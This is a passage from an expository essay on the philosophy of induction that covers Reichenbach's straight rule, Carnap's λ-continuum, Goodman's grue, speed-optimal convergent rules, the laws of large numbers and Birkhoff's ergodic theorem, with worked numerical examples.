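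But 0.03 and 0.9 are different estimates, and a patient will not react to them the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this use of "equivalent descriptions" misleading, because the rules agree only in the limit. Reichenbach also could not appeal to the other kind of simplicity, which relies on the claim that simple rules predict better. If that claim is true, people learned it by induction, and he was still trying to choose the rule for induction.

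Reichenbach seems not to have worried about this choice. He wrote that "this decision is not of a great relevance", since all the rules reach the same value if people use them long enough. He also expected people to correct the plain count with records of other sequences, as in his urn example, and claimed that this makes estimates converge faster. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Lewis Creary found no interpretation of the claim that follows from Reichenbach's premises. Correcting the count this way also requires a rule for learning from the other records, so people would again have to choose a rule.

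### Laplace and Carnap

People have seriously proposed some of the other members of the family. Laplace's rule for m successes in n trials is

(m + 1)/(n + 2).

When every trial has been a success it reduces to the formula (m + 1)/(m + 2) that Laplace applied to sunrises. He reached it by treating every value of the unknown chance p as equally likely beforehand. A value p gives a particular record with m successes in n independent trials the probability p^m (1 − p)^(n−m). Weighting each p by this number and averaging gives

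∫ p^(m+1) (1 − p)^(n−m) dp ÷ ∫ p^m (1 − p)^(n−m) dp = (m + 1)/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is what the straight rule would give after one extra success and one extra failure. Reichenbach could not accept the derivation, because it assumes that there is a chance and that the trials are independent. But that does not exclude the rule. Its correction is (1 − 2m/n)/(n + 2), which is never larger than 1/(n + 2), so it converges whatever anyone thinks of Laplace's reasons.

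In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) Carnap put Laplace's rule and the straight rule into one family. Suppose each case falls into one of k categories, such as the colours of balls in an urn. The estimate for a category with m of the n observed cases is

(m + λ/k)/(n + λ),

where λ is a number from 0 upwards. The formula is a weighted average of the observed frequency m/n, with weight n/(n + λ), and the even share 1/k, with weight λ/(n + λ). In effect, λ is a number of imaginary cases that someone spreads evenly over the categories before looking at any real ones. With λ = 0 there are none, and the formula is the straight rule. With λ = k there is one for each category, which gives (m + 1)/(n + k), or Laplace's rule when k = 2. As λ grows without limit the estimate stays at 1/k whatever happens, and the rule no longer converges. For any finite λ it does, since the correction is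 at most λ/(n + λ).

| Rule | 3 of 3 | 12 of 400 | 60,000 of 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rule (λ = 0) | 1 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| Laplace (λ = 2, k = 2) | 0.800 | 0.0323 | 0.0300 |
| Carnap with λ = 20, k = 2 | 0.565 | 0.0524 | 0.0300 |
| 0.9 for the first million cases | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0300 |

The choice of rule hardly matters with two million cases, but it matters a great deal with three, and few people would say that the straight rule has the most sensible entry in the three-case column. Which rule makes smaller errors depends on the true frequency and the number of cases. Carnap left the choice of λ to the investigator, whereas Salmon wanted to show that only λ = 0 is defensible.

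### Estimates that have to add up

Max Black proposed a more extreme rival, a "counter-inductive" method on which the estimate of a property's frequency is higher the less often people have observed it. The obvious formula is 1 − m/n, where m of the n observed cases have the property. Black argued that this method is as "self-correcting" as the straight rule, because someone who follows it also revises the estimate as data come in. Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, replied that Black's method leads to a contradiction.

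Suppose an urn contains only red, yellow and blue balls, and ten draws give 5 red, 3 yellow and 2 blue. The formula 1 − m/n gives 0.5 for red, 0.7 for yellow and 0.8 for blue. These estimates add up to 2, but the frequencies of the three colours must add up to 1. With k categories the estimates always add up to k − 1, so the formula is consistent only when there are two categories.

This is a weak objection, as Salmon recognised, because the method is easy to repair. Dividing each estimate by k − 1 gives 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, which add up to 1, and the rarest colour still gets the highest estimate. The better reason for rejecting counter-induction is that it misses the limit. With two categories, its estimates approach 1 − p, where p is the limiting frequency, so they are right only if p is 1/2. The straight rule's revisions eventually bring its estimates as close to the limit as anyone likes,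 and in this important sense it corrects itself.

The requirement that estimates add up is more useful against rules that do converge. Salmon's normalizing conditions require that no estimate be negative and that the estimates for mutually exclusive categories covering every case add up to 1. Take the rule m/n + 1/n, which passes Reichenbach's test if one caps the estimate at 1. After the ten draws it gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, a total of 1.3. In general, if we add a correction c(n) that depends only on the number of cases to the estimates for k categories, the total becomes 1 + k·c(n). This equals 1 only if c(n) = 0, so the normalizing conditions rule out every other correction of this kind. This also gives Reichenbach a better argument than the one from smallest risk.

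Laplace's rule survives, provided that the number of categories goes into the formula. For the same ten draws it gives 6/13, 4/13 and 3/13.

### The same evidence in two languages

To exclude the rest of Carnap's family of rules, Salmon added a requirement he called linguistic invariance, which appears in *On Vindicating Induction* (1963). Under this requirement, a rule must not give conflicting estimates for logically equivalent descriptions of the evidence.

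Suppose someone draws three balls and all are red. If she classifies balls as red or not red, then k = 2 and Laplace's rule gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 for red. If she classifies them as red, yellow or blue, then k = 3 and the rule gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 3) = 0.67. The estimates differ only because she has one category for balls that are not red in the first case and two in the second. The estimate depends on k in this way for every λ above 0. With λ = 0, k drops out of the formula, and the estimate is m/n however she classifies the balls.

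Carnap had an answer, since he took estimates to be relative to a language. Knowing that there are three possible colours is arguably different from knowing only that a ball may or may not be red, and different knowledge can support different estimates. This answer works when the people using the two vocabularies know different things, but it doesn't help a single person who knows about all three colours and can describe the draws either way.

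A better reply is to assign the imaginary cases to properties instead of sharing them equally among categories. If red has one imaginary case and yellow and blue have half of one each, then red gets (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 in both vocabularies, "not red" gets 0.2, and yellow and blue get 0.1 each. The estimates add up and do not depend on how anyone groups the colours. So Salmon's two requirements exclude rules that divide the imaginary cases by counting categories, but not every rule that starts from something other than the data. Salmon could fairly ask why red should get a whole case and yellow only half, but that question does not establish the contradiction he had promised.

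### Deriving m/n

The derivation of the straight rule shows what else one has to assume. Suppose the estimate for a property depends only on its frequency x in the sample, so that it is f(x) for some function f. The conditions are:

- additivity: if two properties never occur together and have sample frequencies x and y, then f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)
- f(x) is never negative
- f(1) = 1

Setting y = 0 in the first condition gives f(x) = f(x) + f(0), so f(0) = 0. Suppose each of the n cases in a sample falls into its own category. Each category has frequency 1/n, and together they cover the sample, so n·f(1/n) = f(1) = 1 and f(1/n) = 1/n. For a property that covers m of these categories, f(m/n) = m·f(1/n) = m/n.

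This determines f at every frequency a finite sample can have. Non-negativity is needed only for irrational x. It ensures that f never decreases, so f(x) must lie between every fraction below x and every fraction above it, which means f(x) = x.

The proof is correct, but the assumption that only the sample frequency matters is very strong. Together with convergence, it yields the straight rule without additivity. Take the sequence that repeats 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 forever. After every fifth term the frequency is exactly 3/5, so a rule that depends only on the frequency gives the same estimate f(3/5) each time. The limit is 3/5, and the estimates can approach it only if f(3/5) = 3/5. The same construction works for any fraction. Assuming that sample size is irrelevant also excludes the rules of Laplace and Carnap from the start, because they give different estimates for 3 of 3 and 3,000 of 3,000.

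Additivity becomes useful if we assume only that the formula, which may vary with n, is the same for every property and every way of dividing up the cases. The proof still works for each n separately, and the result is still m/n. Laplace's formula (m + 1)/(n + 2) is not additive, since applying it to each of three colours gives a total of (n + 3)/(n + 2), which is more than 1.

The derivation now depends entirely on the condition that one formula covers every property. If all three balls drawn are red, "red" has occurred in every case, and so has "red or not red". The frequency of "red or not red" is necessarily 1, so a formula that covers both properties must also give "red" an estimate of 1. Likewise, it must give 0 to a colour that nobody has yet seen, just as it does to "red and not red". Laplace's supporters would reject this, because they think a property that might fail to occur deserves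 a different estimate from one that cannot fail, even if the two have the same record so far. The derivation contains no argument against their view.

A rule can also depend on the order of the cases and still converge. Consider a rule that counts only the most recent half of the record, rounding up if n is odd. For even n its estimate is 2h_n − h_(n/2), where h_n is the frequency in the first n cases. If the frequencies approach p, this approaches 2p − p = p. For the twenty coin tosses in the opening section, the rule gives 5/10 where the straight rule gives 11/20. For the alternating sequence with a million 0s in front, it gives 0.5 after two million terms, where the straight rule gives 0.25. Its estimates are plain frequencies within the recent half, so they are never negative, add up to 1, and do not depend on vocabulary. Salmon's two requirements therefore do not exclude it. The derivation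 excludes it only by starting from the assumption that order is irrelevant.

Ian Hacking found Salmon's conclusion remarkable and recorded some difficulties with it in *Salmon's Vindication* (1965). In *One Problem About Induction* (1968), he identified three conditions that together single out the straight rule: additivity, symmetry and invariance. Roughly, additivity is the condition in the proof above, symmetry makes the order of the observations irrelevant, and invariance means that the estimate stays the same when one property is replaced by another with the same pattern of occurrences. Hacking objected that these conditions themselves need a defence. A rule that breaks one of them can still converge to the limiting frequency whenever one exists, so Reichenbach's aim doesn't explain why anyone should accept them.

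The objection has more force against some of the conditions than others. Additivity is connected to the aim, because the limits of three exclusive and exhaustive colours must add up to 1, if they exist. Someone whose estimates add up to 1.3 therefore knows in advance that his errors total at least 0.3. And if he pays 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 for three bets, each of which pays 1 if its colour comes up, he spends 1.30 and gets back 1 whatever happens.

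Symmetry has no such defence on the frequency reading. Rearranging the terms of an infinite sequence can change its limit, so it isn't obvious that someone looking for limits can ignore order. Ignoring order is reasonable for tosses of the same coin, because people believe that earlier tosses don't affect later ones and that the coin doesn't change. It would be unwise when judging surgical results at a hospital that has just replaced its surgeons. Both judgements depend on what people know about the process, and Reichenbach's argument was supposed to do without that kind of knowledge.

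Invariance looks like the most innocent of the three, but it is the one that turns against the straight rule.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. If all the emeralds examined before t were green, they were also all grue. If the straight rule applies to both words, it gives an estimate of 1 for each. But an emerald first examined after t is grue only if it is blue, so the same observations support predicting both that later emeralds will be green and that they will be blue.

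Nobody believes the prediction about blue emeralds. The puzzle is why the evidence supports the other prediction but not this one, when the rule applies to both in the same way. It does not involve any stone changing colour.

The conflict also arises for frequencies between 0 and 1. Suppose a collector has examined 100 stones of a kind that is always green or blue, and 70 were green. Let "grue" mean "green and among the first 100, or blue and examined later". Then 70 of the 100 stones are grue, and the straight rule gives 0.7 as the limiting frequency of grue. The first 100 stones make no difference to a limit, so the limiting frequency of grue equals that of blue. The collector now has two estimates for blue, 0.7 by way of grue and 0.3 by counting blue stones directly. Adding the 0.7 for blue to the 0.7 for green from the direct count gives 1.4, the kind of contradiction that Salmon had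 found in Black's method. The estimate for green by way of grue is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is also what the counter-inductive formula 1 − m/n gives.

Convergence cannot settle whether to count green stones or grue ones. Suppose 70% of the later stones are also green. After 1,000 stones, the grue ones are the 70 early green stones and 270 later blue ones, so the estimate is 0.34 for grue and therefore 0.66 for green. After 10,000 stones the estimate for green is 0.696, and it keeps approaching 0.7. Estimating the frequency of green by counting grue stones therefore also converges, so it belongs to the family m/n + c(n).

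The objection that "grue" is defined by reference to a time works only for someone who has already decided which words are basic. Goodman replied to it by defining "bleen" as applying to things examined before t if they are blue, and to others if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for her the definition of "green" would be the one that mentions a time.

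This is a particular problem for Salmon. He had rejected Laplace's rule because its estimates change with the vocabulary, and now the straight rule's estimates did too. In *On Vindicating Induction* he responded by restricting the rule to words that people can learn by ostension, which means by looking at examples and counter-examples. A person can learn "green" from samples and then recognise a green stone without knowing the date. "Grue" fails this test, because someone looking at a green stone has to know when it was first examined to tell whether it is grue. Salmon argued that with this restriction the straight rule no longer leads to contradictions.

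The restriction gives the answer everyone wants, but it is hard to see what it has to do with finding limits. If emeralds have a limiting frequency of green, they also have one of grue, and counting will find either. People can recognise green at a glance, but that is a fact about human eyes, and using it to predict what later emeralds will look like seems to need an inductive argument.

Brian Skyrms rejected Salmon's solution and any other that works by declaring odd predicates inadmissible. One reason was that Reichenbach's reply about the clairvoyant depends on counting her successes, and "agrees with what the clairvoyant foretold" is a predicate much like "grue". If she foretells green stones up to t and blue ones afterwards, the two predicates apply to exactly the same stones. So Reichenbach's defence of his aim needs predicates of the kind that Salmon wanted to ban. Admitting them makes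 the straight rule give conflicting estimates, but banning them could leave the rule with no frequencies to use in some predictable worlds.

Goodman argues that no account of induction can prefer green to grue. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, replies that this argument depends on a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies. Where the symmetry is perfect, Norton argues, the two may be different notations for the same facts. In ordinary cases it is not perfect, because some facts distinguish green from grue, such as what chemists know about why emeralds have their colour. Accounts of induction that use those facts can escape Goodman's argument. This seems right as a reply to Goodman, but it does not help the straight rule on its own, because the rule uses only m and n.

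### Which rules are fastest

Another way to narrow the choice is to require speed as well as convergence. If the aim is to find the limit, it seems reasonable to want to find it as soon as possible. Juhl's *The Speed-Optimality of Reichenbach's Straight Rule of Induction* (1994) proves that no convergent rule is faster than the straight rule.

The result depends on what "faster" means. For a given sequence with a limit and a given margin, one rule beats another if its estimates come within the margin of the limit for good after fewer observations. A rule is faster than another if it beats the other on at least one sequence and margin and the other never beats it. A convergent rule is speed-optimal if no convergent rule is faster.

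The straight rule is speed-optimal, and the proof is short. Any rival rule must give a different estimate for at least one possible record. Suppose the straight rule's estimate for that record is h and the rival's is lower. If every later case is a 1, the limit is 1, and the straight rule's estimates rise steadily from h, so they stay within 1 − h of the limit. The rival's estimate for that record is further away than that, so the straight rule converges to within 1 − h sooner on this sequence. If the rival's estimate is higher than h, the same argument applies with every later case a 0. Every rival is therefore slower than the straight rule on some sequence, so none can be faster overall.

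The proof uses only the fact that the straight rule's estimate never falls after a 1 and never rises after a 0. Juhl showed that every convergent rule with this feature is speed-optimal, and that some rules without it are too. Laplace's rule has the feature, as does every rule in Carnap's family with a finite λ. Nielsen and Wofsey point out that such rules keep it even if the imaginary cases are not shared evenly, as long as their numbers are fixed. The rule that counts only the most recent half of the record also has it. So the result does not favor the straight rule over any of its serious rivals.

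Juhl proved that uncountably many convergent rules are not speed-optimal, and Nielsen and Wofsey give a simple example. Their rule matches the straight rule except that it gives 0.5 after two 0s. After a single 0 it still gives 0, but its next answer will be 0.5 whichever way the next case turns out, so a rule that also gives 0.5 after a single 0 is faster. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, where the limiting frequency is 0.5, the rule with both changes is within 0.2 of the limit from the first case onward, and the rule with only the first change is within 0.2 from the second.

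Juhl left open how much speed-optimality restricts short-run estimates, and suggested that a real restriction would answer the main intuitive objection to Reichenbach. Nielsen and Wofsey found the exact restriction, which they call dynamic coherence. If a rule gives an estimate after every case, its present estimate must lie between the two estimates it could give after the next case. For example, a rule violates this condition if it gives 0.5 now but will give 0.6 whatever happens next. They proved that a finite set of answers is the beginning of some speed-optimal convergent rule if and only if it satisfies this condition. They left open whether every convergent rule that is dynamically coherent throughout is also speed-optimal.

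The condition excludes the policy of estimating 0.9 for the first million cases and m/n afterwards. Suppose there have been 30,000 successes in the first million. After the millionth case the estimate is still 0.9, but the next estimate will be 0.030 whether or not the next case is a success. The policy is incoherent at that point, so some other rule converges faster.

This is progress, because mere convergence could not exclude even that. Nielsen and Wofsey conclude that Reichenbach's defenders can resist the objection about the short run. But very little is needed to repair the policy. A rule that always gives 0.9 is coherent as long as it lasts, since 0.9 lies between 0.9 and 0.9. After the millionth case, let the rule treat 0.9 as the result of one imaginary case and count afresh, so that after k successes in j further cases the estimate is

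(k + 0.9)/(j + 1).

Nielsen and Wofsey use this construction in their proof, and the resulting rule is speed-optimal. A hospital that followed it would tell its first million patients that their probability of dying is 90%.

Even counter-induction passes this test. Its estimate, 1 − m/n, falls after a 1 and rises after a 0, so it always lies between the two possible next estimates. Someone could use this formula for a million cases and then switch to a counting rule that keeps this property, and no convergent rule would be faster.

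The test is so permissive because a rule fails it only if some other rule is at least as good on every sequence. Laplace's rule and the straight rule are each faster on some sequences. If every case is a 1 and the margin is 0.1, the straight rule is within the margin from the first case and Laplace's only from the eighth. On 1, 0, 1, 0, … with a margin of 0.2, Laplace's rule is within the margin from the first case and the straight rule from the second. To say which is better overall, one would have to say which sequences are more likely, and a definition of speed that counts all sequences alike provides no way to do that.

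## What the law of large numbers and the ergodic theorem prove

Probability theory, unlike a comparison of speeds, lets us treat some sequences as more likely than others. It starts with a process that produces the outcomes and assigns a probability to every finite pattern of results. Mathematicians can then work out which frequencies the process tends to produce and whether the straight rule's estimates will approach the process's probabilities. Reichenbach's argument left open whether a sequence has a limiting frequency. The law of large numbers and the ergodic theorem derive the limit, but only from assumptions about the process.

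### Independent trials

The oldest assumption is that the trials are independent and each has the same chance p of giving a 1. Independence means the results of some trials make no difference to the chances of the others. As before, h_n is the relative frequency of 1s in the first n trials. According to the weak law of large numbers, for any margin ε, the probability that h_n differs from p by ε or more shrinks to zero as n grows.

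The proof uses the variance of a quantity, which is the average squared distance from its mean. A single trial has mean p. It gives a 1, at distance 1 − p, with chance p, and a 0, at distance p, with chance 1 − p. Its variance is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of 1s in n trials has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n for h_n. Now let q be the probability that h_n misses p by ε or more. These misses alone contribute at least qε² to the variance, so

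q ≤ p(1 − p)/(nε²).

If the chance of dying after an operation is 0.03, the probability that the death rate among 10,000 patients differs from 0.03 by 0.01 or more is at most 0.0291.

The weak law concerns one value of n at a time, so it leaves open that in nearly every run h_n might keep deviating from p occasionally, at later and later points. The strong law excludes this, because under the same assumptions h_n converges to p with probability one. Exceptions such as a fair coin landing heads forever are possible, but their total probability is zero.

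The strong law takes only a little more work. We first consider the frequency only when n is a square number. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the probability of a miss at n = k² is at most 1/(4k²ε²), and these bounds have a finite sum. For ε = 0.1 the sum is about 41, so a run has on average no more than about 41 misses at the squares. If infinitely many misses had positive probability, that average would be infinite, so with probability one the misses at the squares eventually stop. The 2k trials between k² and the next square can move the frequency by at most 2k/(k² + 2k) = 2/(k + 2), which shrinks to zero.

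For independent trials, the relative frequency has a limit with probability one, and that limit equals the chance, so the two meanings of "true probability" give the same number. Spanos (2011), in *A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference*, bases the interpretation of probabilities as long-run frequencies on the strong law instead of von Mises's random sequences.

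### From the frequency back to the chance

Skyrms (2014), in *Grades of Inductive Skepticism*, reconstructs how Bernoulli hoped to infer chances from results. With enough trials, the frequency is almost certainly close to the chance. Closeness is symmetric, so after many trials we can take the chance to be close to the observed frequency.

Richard Price objected to this in 1763, in a letter he sent to the Royal Society with a paper by his late friend Thomas Bayes. Bernoulli and Abraham de Moivre had shown how to work out the probable results from a known chance. Price knew of nobody who had solved "the converse problem" of finding, from the numbers of successes and failures, the probability that the chance lies between two given values.

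An example shows why the two problems differ. Someone draws a coin at random from a bag of 999 fair coins and one coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, tosses it 100 times and gets 65 heads. That result is about 54 times as probable with the biased coin as with a fair one, but fair coins are 999 times as common, so the probability that the coin is biased is 54/(999 + 54), or about 5%. Bernoulli's reasoning would instead make it almost certain that the coin is biased. For either kind of coin, the probability that the frequency falls within 0.1 of the chance is at least 96%, and only the biased coin has a chance within 0.1 of 0.65.

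Bernoulli's theorem is true of every coin in the bag. Of all the people who draw a coin and toss it 100 times, at least 96% will get a frequency within 0.1 of their coin's chance of heads. But nearly all of the few who get 65 heads have a fair coin that happened to land heads unusually often, so their frequency is off by 0.15. The inference from 65 heads depends on how common each kind of coin is, which isn't part of the theorem.

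Bayes, in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, supplied the missing part by making the chance the result of a random event. Someone rolls a ball onto a level table, where it is equally likely to stop anywhere, and draws a line through the place where it stops. He then throws a second ball n times and counts how often it lands on one side of the line. The chance of landing on that side equals that side's share of the table, and before the first throw every share is equally likely. Laplace derived his formula (m + 1)/(n + 2) from the same assumption. According to Price's letter, Bayes came to suspect that not everyone would find the assumption reasonable for events about which nobody knows anything, so he moved his reasons for it into a separate comment.

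The exact starting distribution matters little in the long run. Skyrms points out that if it gives some positive probability to every interval of possible chances, a person who updates it on enough independent trials will come close to the true chance, again with probability one. The condition on intervals is necessary. Skyrms gives the example of a dogmatist who is sure that a coin's chance of heads is above 1/2. If the true chance is 1/4, his estimates get stuck near 1/2, while the straight rule's approach 1/4.

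So Bernoulli's conclusion can be proved once someone adds starting probabilities for the chance. On Reichenbach's account nobody has such probabilities before making inductions, and Skyrms argues that doing without them leads to strange bets. Reichenbach compared a posit on the observed frequency to a bet on a die. If we take the comparison literally, Skyrms says, then after six heads in ten tosses Reichenbach would stake his fortune against a penny that the limiting frequency is 0.6, and after one more toss he would be equally sure of a different number. On Bayes's assumption, six heads in ten tosses give a probability of only about 52% that the limit is within 0.1 of 0.6. Reichenbach could refuse such bets, since a blind posit has no known weight, but then the posit doesn't help anyone decide how much to stake.

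### Stationary and ergodic processes

Many real sequences are not independent: wet days tend to follow wet days, and patients on the same ward can infect each other. The lecture notes *Ergodic Properties and Ergodic Limits* treat the laws for independent trials as special cases of more general theorems that also cover dependent trials. Stating these theorems requires four definitions.

The shift deletes the first term of a sequence and moves the others up one place, so 1, 0, 0, 1, … becomes 0, 0, 1, …. A process is stationary if the shift does not change the probabilities. A pattern such as 1, 1, 0 is then as probable at the start as at any later place.

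An event is invariant if the shift never moves a sequence into or out of it. "The relative frequency of 1s converges to 1/2" is invariant, because deleting the first term of a sequence doesn't affect the limit. "The sequence contains a 1" is not invariant, because the shift turns 1, 0, 0, 0, … into 0, 0, 0, …, which contains no 1. A stationary process is ergodic if every invariant event has probability 0 or 1. Each long-run feature of an ergodic process is therefore either present with probability 1 or absent with probability 1.

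George Birkhoff proved the main theorem in 1931. It applies to any event A defined by what happens from a given place in the sequence onwards, such as "this term is 1" or "this term is 1 and the next is 0". If the process is stationary, the fraction of the first n places at which A occurs converges with probability one as n grows. The limit may differ from run to run, but its average over all runs, weighted by their probabilities, is the probability of A.

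If the process is also ergodic, the limit is the same in almost every run and equals the probability of A. This follows from the first part. For any number c, "the limit is at most c" is an invariant event, so by ergodicity its probability is 0 or 1. The limit is therefore constant across almost all runs, so it equals its average, which is the probability of A.

The theorem came out of statistical mechanics, where physicists needed to justify replacing the average of a quantity over time in one system with its average over all the states the system could be in. According to *Ergodic theorem, ergodic theory, and statistical mechanics*, this problem was sixty years old when Birkhoff and John von Neumann published their theorems at almost the same time. Von Neumann proved a weaker kind of convergence, in which the average squared distance between the frequency and its limit shrinks to zero.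 Birkhoff's theorem applies to individual runs, which is what an observer with a single sequence needs.

### Why stationarity is enough

The proof in the lecture notes *The Almost-Sure Ergodic Theorem* works by covering a long run with well-behaved stretches. Let p be the probability of a 1, and let U be the highest level that the frequency of 1s in a run keeps returning to, however far the run goes. In the run whose alternating blocks of 1s and 0s double in length, U is 2/3. Deleting the first term of a run doesn't change U, so U is the same whichever term we start from.

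From any starting place, some stretch of terms contains 1s with a frequency of at least U minus a small margin. We can call this a good stretch. Some places need a longer stretch than others, but we can choose a length N that is enough for all but a tiny share of places. We can then cover a run much longer than N from left to right, starting each good stretch where the last one ended and skipping a term wherever no good stretch of length N or less begins. The good stretches cover nearly all of the run, so the frequency of 1s in the whole run can't be much below U.

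We use stationarity when we average over runs. Every position has the same probability p of a 1, so the average frequency in a run of any fixed length is exactly p. The places that have to be skipped are also equally rare at every position. Together these imply that the average of U is at most p. The same argument for 0s shows that the lowest level to which the frequency keeps returning is on average at least p. Since this level can't be above U, the highest such level, the two must be equal in almost every run, so the frequency converges.

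Keane and Petersen's *Easy and nearly simultaneous proofs of the Ergodic Theorem* (2006) gives a version of the proof that takes about a page and also cuts the run into strings of at most N terms.

The choice of N rules out sequences like the doubling blocks. A reader who starts at the beginning of a block of 0s has to go through that whole block and all of the next one before the frequency of 1s gets back to 2/3. The blocks keep growing, so no fixed N is enough for most places. A stationary process produces such a sequence with probability zero.

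### A chain and a pair of coins

Consider a process with two states, 0 and 1, that starts in either with probability 1/2. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Each term then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 of being 1, and the process is stationary. Successive terms are far from independent, because a 1 is followed by another 1 nine times out of ten. But the dependence fades with distance. The probability that two terms k steps apart are equal is

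1/2 + 0.8^k/2,

which is 0.9 for neighbours, about 0.55 at ten steps and about 0.51 at twenty.

The chain is ergodic because the dependence between its terms fades with distance. Any event can be approximated arbitrarily closely by an event about finitely many terms. If the event is invariant, the approximation works equally well when shifted along the sequence. When the shift is large enough, the original and shifted approximations are almost independent. An invariant event must therefore be independent of itself, so its probability P satisfies P = P × P, which means P is 0 or 1.

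The frequency of 1s therefore tends to 1/2 in almost every run, and so do the straight rule's estimates. The variance argument for independent trials also works here. Terms k steps apart have covariance 0.8^k/4, and adding these up shows that the variance of h_n is at most 9/(4n), nine times the largest value it could have with independent trials. The rule therefore needs more data here than it does with independent trials.

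Predicting the next term takes more than the overall frequency of 1s, which is 1/2. Birkhoff's theorem also covers patterns, so the frequency of "1 followed by 1" tends to 0.45. Dividing this by the frequency of 1s gives 0.9, which is the limit of the straight rule's estimates when the rule is applied only to terms that follow a 1. Reichenbach allowed for sequences like this, in which a term depends only on the one before it, and called the dependence a transfer of probability.

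A process can be ergodic even if the dependence between its terms never fades. In an example from *The Generalized Asymptotic Equipartition Property* (2007), the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, … with probability 1/2 and 0, 1, 0, 1, … with probability 1/2, so the first term determines all the others. But shifting either sequence by one term gives the other, so an invariant event contains both or neither and has probability 1 or 0, as ergodicity requires.

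Suppose that someone draws one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin has a 0.9 chance of heads and the other 0.1. Before the draw, every toss has probability 0.5 of being heads, and the process is stationary because the sequence of tosses is stationary for each coin. It is not ergodic, because the event that the frequency of heads tends to 0.9 is invariant and has probability 1/2.

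| | Fair coin | Two-state chain | One of two coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 at any place | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that neighbouring terms are equal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Probability that the first ten terms are equal | 0.002 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Limit of the frequency of 1s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 |

The straight rule will settle on 0.9 or 0.1 here, never on 0.5. This suits someone who has to bet on the coin in hand, because that coin's chance of heads is 0.9 or 0.1. The probability of heads is 0.5 only for the draw and the toss together. Estimating it by counting would require many draws, with one toss after each.

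Short records don't distinguish the chain from the pair of coins. After ten 1s in a row, the straight rule's estimate is 1 in both cases, and the probability that the next term is a 1 is about 0.9. But the limit is 0.5 for the chain and almost certainly 0.9 for the coin, because ten 1s are 9^10 (about 3.5 billion) times as likely with the 0.9 coin as with the other.

### What a single run can reveal

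The pair of coins is typical of stationary processes that are not ergodic. By the ergodic decomposition theorem, which *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) states alongside Birkhoff's, every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, as if someone drew an ergodic process at random and then let it run. Bayes's table is a mixture with infinitely many components, one for each position of the line. Before the first ball stops, every later throw has probability 1/2 of success, but the frequency of success tends to the share of the table on the chosen side.

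The lecture notes *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components* give a short argument that the components don't overlap. If two ergodic processes differ, they give some event different probabilities. The frequency of that event tends to one value in almost every run of the first process and to another in almost every run of the second. An infinite run therefore identifies its component. One can even construct the component from the run by taking each finite pattern's limiting frequency as its probability.

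In a stationary process, the straight rule therefore finds the probability of the event in the component the run belongs to, but it can't find the weights of the mixture. Someone who tosses the 0.9 coin forever learns its chance to any desired precision, but gets no evidence that a different coin could have been drawn.

### Rows and columns

Reichenbach described the same situation without chances. He arranged sequences under one another in a lattice, giving frequencies along the rows and down the columns. He held that the row and column frequencies are logically independent, and that taking them to be equal requires a special postulate.

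If each row comes from drawing one of the two coins afresh and tossing it endlessly, each row has a limit of 0.9 or 0.1 and each column has a limit of 0.5. If each row is a run of the two-state chain, rows and columns both have a limit of 0.5. Reichenbach noted that lattices with this kind of transfer matter in physics, for example when liquids mix. Each row can represent a molecule moving between the left and right halves of a vessel. The row frequency is then the share of time one molecule spends on the left, and the column frequency is the share of molecules on the left at one moment.

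Mathematicians proved that the rows and columns agree under ergodicity. Reichenbach had to postulate this agreement, and they replaced his postulate with the assumption of ergodicity. The proof also relies on an assumption about probability that limiting frequencies don't satisfy.

Take a lattice in which row 1 has one 1 followed by 0s forever, row 2 has two 1s followed by 0s, and so on:

1 0 0 0 0 …
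1 1 0 0 0 …
1 1 1 0 0 …
1 1 1 1 0 …

Every row contains only finitely many 1s, so the limiting frequency of 1s in each row is 0. Every column contains only finitely many 0s, so the limiting frequency of 1s in each column is 1. If we treat the column frequencies as probabilities, a 1 has probability 1 at every place, and the process counts as stationary. By Birkhoff's theorem, the row limits should then average 1, but they are all 0.

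The theorem fails here because its proof assumes, as Kolmogorov's axioms do, that infinitely many zeros cannot add up to 1. The share of rows with exactly k 1s is 0 for every k, yet every row has a finite number of 1s. The covering argument fails at the choice of N, because the length needed to see mostly 0s grows without bound from row to row. Reichenbach's definition of probability allows such a lattice, so on his reading the theorem needs an extra postulate, and he was right to ask for one.

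### When limits exist at all

Stationarity is sufficient for limiting frequencies to exist, but not necessary. If the two-state chain always starts in state 1, its early terms are more likely to be 1s, so it isn't stationary, but the frequency of 1s still tends to 1/2. Gray and Kieffer's *Asymptotically Mean Stationary Measures* (1980) gives necessary and sufficient conditions.

A process is asymptotically mean stationary if, for every event A, the average of the probabilities that A occurs from place 1, from place 2, and so on up to place n converges as n grows. The probabilities can keep changing as long as their running averages converge. Timo, Blackmore and Hanlen (2009) state in *Word-Valued Sources* that a process has this property exactly when the long-run average of every bounded measurement exists with probability one. An event's long-run frequency is the long-run average of a measurement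 that is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise.

One direction is easy to prove. An event's frequency in the first n places, averaged over all runs, equals the average of its probabilities at those places. So if the frequency converges in almost every run, the average of the probabilities must converge too.

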